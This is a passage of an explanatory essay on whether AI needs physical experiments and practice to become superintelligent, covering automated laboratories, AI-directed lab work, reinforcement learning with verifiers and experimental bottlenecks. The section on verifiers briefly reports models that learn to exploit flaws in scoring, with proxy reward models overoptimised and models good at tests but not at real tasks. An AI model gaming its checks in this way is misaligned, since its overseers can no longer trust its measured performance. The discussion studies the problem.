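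Physicists understood the general problem. Lord Rayleigh had explained in 1878 that a pressure wave grows if the flame releases extra heat when the pressure is already high. In the 1950s Luigi Crocco, an Italian engineer at Princeton, developed a theory that used two numbers to predict whether an engine would be stable: how strongly the burning responded to pressure, and the delay between fuel injection and burning. But nobody could calculate either number for a new injector, so engineers had to estimate them from tests. Small engines were a poor guide because the waves behaved differently in a chamber as large as the F-1's.

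NASA and Rocketdyne, which made the engine, ran roughly 2,000 full-scale tests between late 1962 and 1966, about ten a week. At first they had trouble telling whether a design was stable, because an unstable one could run smoothly many times before it failed. If an injector became unstable in 2% of firings, for example, engineers would need about 150 smooth firings in a row to be 95% confident that a new one was better.

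They avoided the wait by setting off a small explosive charge in the chamber while the engine was running. This produced the dangerous disturbance on demand, so they could measure how long it took to die away in every firing. They could then compare two injectors after a few firings instead of hundreds.

The engineers tried many injectors. They attached copper baffles that divided the injector's face into 13 compartments and obstructed waves travelling across it. They also enlarged the fuel holes and changed the angles at which the jets met. In the final version, the pressure settled within a tenth of a second after an explosion. All 65 F-1 engines that flew on Saturn V rockets worked, and none suffered destructive instability.

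Theory had suggested that baffles might help, but the engineers needed tests to find which combination of baffles, hole sizes and angles would stabilise this engine. Good planning reduced the number of tests. The engineers approved the final injector without a complete explanation of why it worked. The explosive charges are a clear example of choosing an action for what it will reveal.

The people who built the F-1 rocket engines knew things that the drawings left out. When NASA engineers took apart a surviving engine in the early 2010s, they still had the original documents. But the builders had fitted and welded many parts by hand and had made small, unrecorded adjustments to individual engines. The NASA engineers had to scan the parts to find out what the builders had made.

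### Adam and the self-driving laboratories

Ross King's robot Adam was the first machine to plan and carry out experiments in search of new biology. It could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, each measuring how a strain of yeast grew in a particular mixture of nutrients. Robots moved the samples, while people restocked supplies and removed waste. In 2009 King and his colleagues reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about which genes produced 13 enzymes, and that its measurements supported 12 of the hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. They checked some of Adam's conclusions by hand.

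Adam needed little tacit knowledge because its builders had already reduced the work to one type of measurement and made that measurement reliable. In his 2026 survey, King still ranks people above machines in "tacit experimental understanding". He describes Adam's successor Eve, which searched for drugs, as the model for today's self-driving laboratories. In these laboratories, a program uses the results of each batch of experiments to choose the next, which robots carry out.

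The best-known dispute about an automated laboratory concerns A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It identified its products by comparing their X-ray patterns with predicted ones. A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had not made any new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known compound in which different metals were mixed at random, rather than the predicted compound, in which each metal had its own fixed positions. The A-Lab team replied that they had wanted to show what an automated laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better.

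The robots had mixed and heated the powders successfully. If the critics are right, the mistake was in identifying the resulting powders, which took the same kind of judgement that Hacking's biologists made about the dots. A program that scores its own experiments can repeat such a mistake thousands of times without anyone noticing.

CRESt, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 tests in three months, its designers reported in 2025. It found a fuel-cell catalyst made of eight elements that produced 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. CRESt also used cameras and a vision model to look for faults, such as a misplaced sample, and suggested corrections to the researchers.

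In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a language model, to an automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. After more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds, it had reduced the cost of producing the protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out, while human staff prepared and loaded the ingredients and improved the procedure. The trial covered only one protein, and the best mixture for another might be different.

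*Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that laboratories such as A-Lab and CRESt act without much scientific understanding. When an experiment fails, these systems adjust the settings instead of reconsidering the hypothesis. Most use robot arms fixed beside particular instruments, and people still do a great deal of work to set them up, debug them and adapt them to new experiments. Much of the laser builders' work in Collins's study was of this kind. A self-driving laboratory can run the same kind of experiment thousands of times, but it can't yet build a new instrument for a new question, as the Wright brothers did with hacksaw blades and spoke wire.

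### AI that directs people

An AI without robots can still tell people what to do. The best test so far of whether this works for beginners is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. They had eight weeks to attempt biology tasks, including growing cells and assembling DNA.

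About 5% of the participants with language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, which is not a meaningful difference. Those with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, a gap that chance could just about explain. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial rules out a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but not a smaller but useful one, and it can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

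Those same models were already very good at answering written questions about laboratory problems. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical difficulties in the laboratory, OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. A model's ability to solve a well-described problem evidently doesn't help beginners much if they can't describe the problem or don't notice it. For example, a beginner whose cells are dying may not know to mention the colour of the liquid.

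Instructions from an AI are much more useful to people who already have the manual skills to carry them out. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that, in work with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 had improved a standard procedure for copying DNA in bacteria. GPT-5 proposed changes, trained scientists did all the lab work and reported the results, and GPT-5 proposed more changes. The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many successful copies as the starting procedure.

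Companies also sell laboratory work as a service. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets, and eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Adaptyv lets both people and AI agents submit designs online, and its automated equipment runs the tests. An AI with an account and a budget can therefore get a standard measurement like this without operating the equipment itself.

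A superintelligence may need little help analysing laboratory results. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check what a sample contains. Claude finished the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. The samples were routine and the instruments were working, so this doesn't test whether Claude would have recognised a faulty instrument.

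### The enzyme system that Anthropic announced

Anthropic's biology result of September 2026, which the company credited to Claude, also relied on people for the laboratory work. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team gave AI agents a single brief, to search 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it. The agents worked without human input, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports.

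An agent found the announced system while doing another job. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed a series of evenly spaced repeats. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. This was a little like Herschel noticing the heat from his filters, since the agent followed up something odd that it wasn't looking for, although it was working in a database that other people had filled.

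Anthropic's scientists then did the physical tests and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNA molecules. In data that others had published on one virus, these molecules made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after it infected a bacterium. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active.

Anthropic says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company's technical report suggests that humans contributed more than that, at least after the initial search. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the report's account that the human authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude might one day operate laboratory equipment, "but we aren't doing that today".

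Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, disputes that the find was new. He says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. The team had also shared unpublished work with Claude. Anthropic replied that Claude did not train on users' conversations. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that the company used it. He thinks it more likely that earlier knowledge and human guidance contributed more than the company's description suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, said such systems do "grunt work" very well when experts direct them, and noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

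The agents did no laboratory work, so the result is evidence about noticing and searching but not about laboratory skill, even if Claude found the pattern entirely by itself.

| Project | What the AI did | Who or what did the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2009 | chose hypotheses and experiments, interpreted growth measurements | robots, with people restocking supplies and removing waste |
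| A-Lab, 2023 | chose recipes and identified the products | robots beside fixed instruments |
| CRESt, 2025 | chose catalyst recipes and looked for faults | robots, with researchers to act on its warnings |
| GPT-5 with Red Queen Bio, 2025 | proposed changes to a procedure | trained scientists |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo, 2026 | designed mixtures for making a protein | robots, with staff preparing ingredients and improving the procedure |
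| Claude's protein designs, 2026 | designed the proteins | two outside companies, one with an automated laboratory |
| Anthropic's enzyme search, 2026 | searched a database and wrote reports | Anthropic's scientists |

### Is laboratory skill a separate capacity?

Polanyi's example of the cyclist suggests that skill requires more than knowledge, since someone could know all the physics of bicycles and still fall off. The Active Site trial found that excellent written advice did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers. If skill comes only from practice, a mind that became superb at prediction and planning by reading would still lack it.

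The opposing view is that the cyclist is predicting and planning without words. To stay upright, the cyclist must anticipate how the bicycle will respond to the handlebars and move accordingly. These predictions improve with practice because the cyclist learns from errors. A robot learns to ride or to turn a Rubik's cube in much the same way, and its designers don't have to add a separate faculty for skill. On this view, a bookish mind lacks data about how hands, tools and materials behave.

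The evidence from machines favours the second view, though only for narrow tasks. No robot has yet shown the general practical skill of a good technician, who can set up an unfamiliar instrument, notice when a pump sounds wrong and work around a missing part. Perhaps more practice of the same kind would be enough. Until a machine does it, we can't rule out that people have some further ability that helps them learn from so few attempts.

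It may matter more for forecasts that one mind doesn't need to have all the skills. The Wright brothers' mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built their first engine in about six weeks. A superintelligence could likewise employ people who already know how to grease a thread or align a laser. GPT-5's work with Red Queen Bio is an early example.

An AI that relies on people to run its experiments learns only what they notice and pass on. British physicists building TEA lasers could telephone people who had succeeded, but some still failed because neither side knew which detail to mention. Cameras and automatic records would reduce this problem. If the builders had photographed every TEA laser in Britain, including the failures, and noted which ones worked, an AI comparing the photographs and notes might well have spotted before the physicists did that one wire had to be short.

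## Practice, and feedback that can be checked

An AI comparing photographs of lasers would also need the notes on which lasers worked, to check its guesses. A verifier is anything a system can use to check whether its answer is right, such as a working laser, a proof checker or a suite of software tests. Since about 2024, AI companies have developed much of their models' new skill by having them practise on problems with reliable verifiers that are easy to run. If that skill carried over to everything else, a machine could become superintelligent by practising entirely inside a data centre.

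### How a model learns from a verifier

Developers call this kind of practice reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ. The verifier gives each attempt a score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A program then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal settings, to make the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. In one common version, the adjustment is proportional to

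Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log π(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is one of the attempts, rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the average score on that problem, and π(aᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to that attempt. The last factor, ∇ log π(aᵢ), is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest.

Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing. This nearly always happens on a problem the model solves once in 1,000 tries, since eight attempts have only a 0.8% chance of including a success. With 1,000 attempts, the chance rises to 63%. When scoring takes few resources, the model can therefore make enough attempts to practise on harder problems.

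The scores also have to be reliable. If a model is right 1% of the time and the verifier passes 5% of wrong answers, about five-sixths of the rewards will go to wrong answers. Training will then teach the model to make whatever mistakes the verifier misses.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a simple verifier can greatly improve a language model. It trained the model on problems whose final answers a program could check, without giving it worked solutions to imitate at that stage. The model's score on a competition for American school students rose from 16% to 71%.

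Many tasks have no program that can check the answers, so developers use substitutes, such as a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. In 2022, Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when training relies too heavily on a substitute. They used a large model to stand in for human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. As they optimised answers to score well on a small model, that model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

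### Mathematics without experiments

In mathematics, a program can check proofs on the same computers that run the AI. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

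The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Nobody could read that much in a day, but people certified it as correct by the next afternoon. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they did it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, then accepted the raw proof. One independent checker took only about 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Like Hacking's biologists with their two microscopes, the mathematicians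 relied on instruments that were unlikely to share a fault.

People are taking longer to understand the proof than they took to check it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks succeeded, including on a much shorter version from 25 November. He also offers a 265-page draft guide in ordinary mathematical language, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. A machine can therefore establish a theorem before anyone can explain it in a way that satisfies mathematicians.

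A system that usually fails can still be useful if its answers are easy to check, as OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. A laboratory that spent months on each problem could hardly keep going at that success rate, but the rate is very good when a failed attempt uses only some computing time. Someone still has to pick out the successes. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error. A proof checker catches errors of this kind if somebody has translated the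 argument into code.

We may still learn little about the physical world from a correct proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes how, in September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the standard equations for the flow of air and water, and wrote out the result in Lean. The proof establishes that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under these equations. Lean can check that this result follows from the equations, but not that the equations describe real air. Air consists of molecules and can't reach infinite speed, so the equations must stop describing it before the breakdown. The proof also doesn't give the lift of a wing.

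### Calculations in physics

Theoretical physics is closer to experiment, since its theories are about the world. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search, at an average cost of under $3 a problem, and 46 without it. One problem concerned disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. The expected method was to solve the flow equations numerically, which nobody could have done for the Wright brothers in 1901.

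The physicists at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right.

Contributors often made a problem by changing some details of a calculation in one of their recent papers, so most of the problems require known techniques and little originality. The only one that Astra missed with web access, and that no model solved, instead gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. This is closer to what Kepler did, but it was a single problem, and its solution depended partly on a loose reading of the question.

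The physicists point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research. Someone must first construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents propose new problems that focus on uninteresting details, and are poor at switching to an easier, related problem when the original is too hard. The physicists haven't measured this and accept that others may have had different experiences.

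These successes in mathematics and physics show that reasoning alone can achieve a lot when the answer follows from axioms or an accepted theory. The agents' ability to do laboratory work remains almost untested. None of them had to decide whether an odd reading came from a loose cable, and the physics problems specified which theory to use.

### Reed's argument for practice in the world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks that AI systems doing AI research inside a data centre would become superb at tests without becoming good at much else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed argues that:

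- It is impossible to get good at most things without practice.
- AI companies lack the data that their models would need for this practice, and for most tasks the data don't exist at all.
- Simulation can't supply the missing data.
- Broad superintelligence will therefore have to wait until companies have put AI to work throughout the economy.

Reed expects this to be slow and expensive, but he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. He credits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with a version of the same view. Patel has argued that workers are valuable largely because they learn on the job, which language models do badly. Once AI can learn this way, copies working in many jobs could pool what they learn. Patel thinks they might quickly amount to a superintelligence even if nobody improved their algorithms further. Both men consider deployment essential, but Patel thinks it could lead to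 very rapid progress.

### How far skill carries over

Reed argues that models become good only at what they practise, and he cites their uneven abilities as evidence. Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on each task to correct one failure in a leading model. If practice in programming made models good at everything, nobody would pay for this work. Epoch AI, a research group, also gives him some support in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

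But models can do well at tasks they haven't practised. For example, four months after Reed's essay, GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Some habits that practice in mathematics rewards, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that isn't working, are useful in almost any investigation.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tested models both on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that are hard to score. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on tasks with checkable answers were about an hour in March 2025 and now double roughly every 3.6 months. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,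 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

For one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, as Faisal notes, so nobody can yet say how fast models are improving at them.

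Performance on real work suggests that much of the skill does not carry over. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task their models could complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine for Google's. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours. Some of the gap may come from how the companies measured success or which tasks employees chose to give the models.

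Errors in METR's measurements probably explain little of the trend in time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that mistakes about how long people take to complete the tasks could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

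Reed is therefore right that practice with a verifier helps most on tasks similar to those practised. But the gains on unfamiliar games and on METR's judgement tasks count against his view that each skill needs its own practice.

### Missing data and better learners

Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He thinks most other skills are in that position, because people have written down advice about them but not the steps of the work. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that nobody keeps a public record of how companies raise money like the one programmers keep of their code. He adds that learning more from each example won't help if there are no examples.

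However, there is usually something relevant to learn from. Someone raising money for a company for the first time has probably negotiated over other things. People also show that a learner can manage with far fewer examples than today's models use. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion word fragments. Children also start with what they inherit through evolution, but the human genome can hold only about 750 megabytes of information.

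Reed doubts that AI companies have made much progress towards this kind of learning. He attributes most of their efficiency gains to better data rather than better algorithms. Even if he is right about the past, automated researchers might do better.

His premise is strongest for facts that nobody has recorded. At first, no text mentioned that the TEA laser needed a short wire, so even a clever reader could not have learned this by reading. But a very good learner might have needed only a few failed lasers to find out, far less than years of deployment across the economy.

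### Simulated practice

Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't replace practice in the world. The first is that a machine can't tell whether it is improving if its test is a poor substitute for the real task. In SWE-bench, a set of programming problems taken from real projects, the people who maintain the projects would reject almost half the solutions that pass the automatic tests. The second reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that people reveal what they want by what they buy and do, so the data about a new product don't exist until somebody offers it to them.

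The Hayekian argument applies to customers more than to nature. Whether a protein sticks to its target doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and a company can find out by paying one laboratory to make and test it. Simulation can supply most of the practice when the laws are known and easy to compute, as with racing drones. Otherwise the machine needs experiments, but it doesn't need to work in shops and schools. Reed's premises therefore support a weaker conclusion for science than for business. He allows for something like this when he suggests that an AI company could build its own factories and record the workers, though he expects that to take time and a lot of money.

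Engineering falls between the two. Reed doubts that a future model could design a better military drone without feedback from soldiers or from early prototypes that crash. The soldiers would know what they need from a drone, much as Vincenti's test pilots knew which aircraft were pleasant to fly, and an engineer has to learn this from them.

Another objection to Reed is that a machine could leave the data centre knowing little about most jobs but able to learn them very fast. In Drexler's terms, it would have the ability to learn but not yet the competence. Reed replies that its designers couldn't tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

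Designers can invent thousands of worlds with hidden rules and measure how quickly a system works them out. OpenAI trained its robot hand's controller this way, and the controller showed signs of adjusting to the real hand and cube as it used them. But invented worlds reflect their designers' assumptions. For example, a system that had practised only in simulators that carry out every instruction exactly might be slow to check for a badly fitted cable.

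### When each test is slow and uncertain

Verifiers differ greatly in how long they take and in what they can miss.

| Question | What checks the answer | Usual wait | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | a proof checker | seconds to hours | the theorem may not be the one people meant |
| Does this program work? | a suite of tests | seconds to minutes | faults that no test covers |
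| Does this molecule stick to its target? | a laboratory measurement | days to weeks | harm elsewhere in the body |
| Does this drug help patients? | clinical trials | years | rare side effects |
| Was this research worth doing? | its influence on later work | years to decades | value that nobody has noticed yet |

Zitnik contrasts mathematics, where a system can generate and score huge numbers of candidates at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems, and its developers can score 1,000 attempts at a time. Scoring them all will take 80 minutes if each batch takes a minute, but about three years if each batch takes two weeks in a laboratory.

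Biomedical results are also less certain than proofs, which a sound proof checker can verify in one run. Suppose 5% of a machine's hypotheses are correct, and an experiment supports 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. A hypothesis that passes has only a 30% chance of being correct. If it also passes a second, independent experiment, the chance rises to 77%. The second experiment has to differ enough from the first to avoid repeating its faults.

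Some laboratory measurements are quick enough for a machine to learn from many of them, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo. But these quick measurements are usually stand-ins for what people care about. A drug can work well on cells in a dish and fail in patients, and about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. A model rewarded only for results in the dish could become very good at finding drugs that work there without getting better at finding drugs that work in patients.

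In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue that science often requires changing the test itself. More samples can't separate two explanations that predict the same measurements, and a search won't find a property that its scoring ignores. Their system, GALILEO, designs small protein fragments called peptides, which robots make and test. They report that over five rounds it used the results to revise its designs and arrived at a general rule for designing later peptides.

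Five rounds are far too few for ordinary reinforcement learning, so a system limited to five has to work out why each result occurred, as well as whether it was good or bad. Yang and colleagues note that an unexpected result may mean the theory is wrong, but it may also come from a faulty measurement, a departure from the procedure or a hidden, uncontrolled cause.

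## How much physical experiments slow a fast thinker

A machine that needs only five rounds of experiments still has to wait for each round to finish. If it thinks thousands of times faster than people, it may spend nearly all its time waiting. Its speed of discovery would then depend mostly on how quickly laboratories can run experiments and how quickly materials and living things respond.

### Kelly and Amodei on the limits of thinking

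Kevin Kelly argued in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium, that not much would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He was answering people who expected such an AI to transform the world within days. In one scenario he quotes, the AI learns to design proteins in a few hours, emails orders to online laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. Kelly argued that experiments on living things take "calendar time", because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. A faster simulation would not remove the wait, in his view, since somebody would have to check it against the real thing at the real thing's pace.

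Part of the scenario has come true, since outside companies have made and tested proteins that Claude designed. Nobody has produced the self-assembling machine.

Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science but doesn't estimate by how much. In his later post *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he says that solving problems also requires imagination, perseverance and intuition. These are traits of a mind, so they don't support his original point about experiments.

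Dario Amodei does give an estimate. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would limit what they could do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
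- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials.
- The laws of physics can't be broken.

Amodei compares a fast thinker limited by physical experiments to an air force short of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He expects these limits to loosen over time, because intelligent machines would invent better instruments and methods.

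For biology, he guesses that such an AI would make major discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one. 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate as 100 years in one, so he must be doubting the waiting time rather than the rate. If a treatment needs eight rounds of experiments in sequence and each takes three months, it will take two years, however many other treatments researchers develop alongside it.

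Amodei argues for a tenfold speed-up because a few researchers make most of the major discoveries, often several each, and because many discoveries could have come earlier. He says biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. However, some of that delay was due to a lack of data. In 2003 the microbiologist Francisco Mojica searched public databases for matches to about 4,500 of the DNA sequences found between CRISPR repeats. Only 88 matched anything, but most of the matches were to viruses and other invaders, so he suggested that CRISPR was an immune system. In 1990, even a cleverer biologist would have had far fewer sequences to search.

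### The arithmetic of faster research

Suppose a project spends a share E of its time on experiments and the rest on thinking. If experiments become x times as fast and thinking s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (E/x + (1 − E)/s)

The part of a project that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole project can go, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If experiments take 70% of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. If better thinking also cuts the time spent on experiments to a fifth, the project becomes 1/0.14 = 7.1 times as fast.

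| Share of time spent on experiments | Thinking 10 times as fast | Infinitely fast thinking | Infinitely fast thinking, and experiments 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 | 50 |

When experiments take most of the time, thinking ten times as fast brings nearly all the benefit that faster thinking can. After that, the machine can finish much sooner only by spending less time on experiments.

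Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the projections from its economic model. If AI did all the work that isn't physical, scientific output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. With current AI, the model puts the gain at 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry.

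The laboratory figure is higher than the 2.5 in the table, perhaps because the model keeps the research budget fixed, so money saved on thinking could pay for more laboratory work. The figure may also overstate the speed of research, because a project can take a long time even when it involves little physical work. A biologist might spend ten minutes feeding cells and then wait a week for them to grow.

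Better thinking can reduce the number of tests as well as the time between them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, between 22% and 35% of Claude's protein designs bound to their targets. If each design has an independent 22% chance of binding, testing ten gives a 92% chance of at least one success. If each has a 1% chance, reaching the same 92% would take about 250 designs. But a laboratory can test 250 designs at once, so better designs may save much more money than time. Saving time requires fewer or shorter rounds of testing.

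*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that choose hypotheses to test one at a time. An "ordinary" agent picks the best available hypothesis 10% of the time and a "superintelligent" one 90% of the time, and both pick at random otherwise. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the ordinary agent finds a useful one in 19% of its tests and the superintelligent one in 91%, which makes it 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses get rarer, but it can never be more than nine times as fast.

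In Luuk's simulated physical world, where each test took 100 times as long as in the digital one, the superintelligent agent finished 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one. Good choices can therefore save a lot of time even when tests are slow. But an agent that always chose the best hypothesis still needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital world. Luuk's assumptions limit how fast an agent can finish, because he defined intelligence as a probability, which can't exceed 100%, and fixed the length of a test. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption that test length is fixed.

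### Ways round a slow test

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a civilisation of very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results, but they expect such minds to notice the delay and try to shorten it. They suggest six ways to do this, each of which suits some experiments better than others.

| Method | Works when… | Fails when… |
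|---|---|---|
| Reuse old data | somebody has already measured the right thing | the old data fit every hypothesis equally well |
| Find a quicker test | an early sign reliably predicts the final result | the early sign improves while the final result gets worse |
| Run many rough tests at once | their errors are independent | they all share the same fault |
| Combine several tests in one | the effects can be separated afterwards | the things being tested interfere with one another |
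| Build faster apparatus | people or machines cause the delay | the thing under study is itself slow |
| Build something that works under every likely guess | one design can cover all the guesses | the guesses call for opposite designs, or all of them are wrong |

Quicker tests can be dangerous in medicine. In the 1980s doctors gave many survivors of heart attacks drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. A trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. A researcher who had looked only at heartbeats would have wrongly concluded within days that the drugs protected patients.

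Many rough tests can replace a good one if they fail for different reasons. If a test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such independent tests is right about 98% of the time. But if a drug works only on cells in a dish, testing it on 25 dishes of the same cells will give the same misleading result 25 times.

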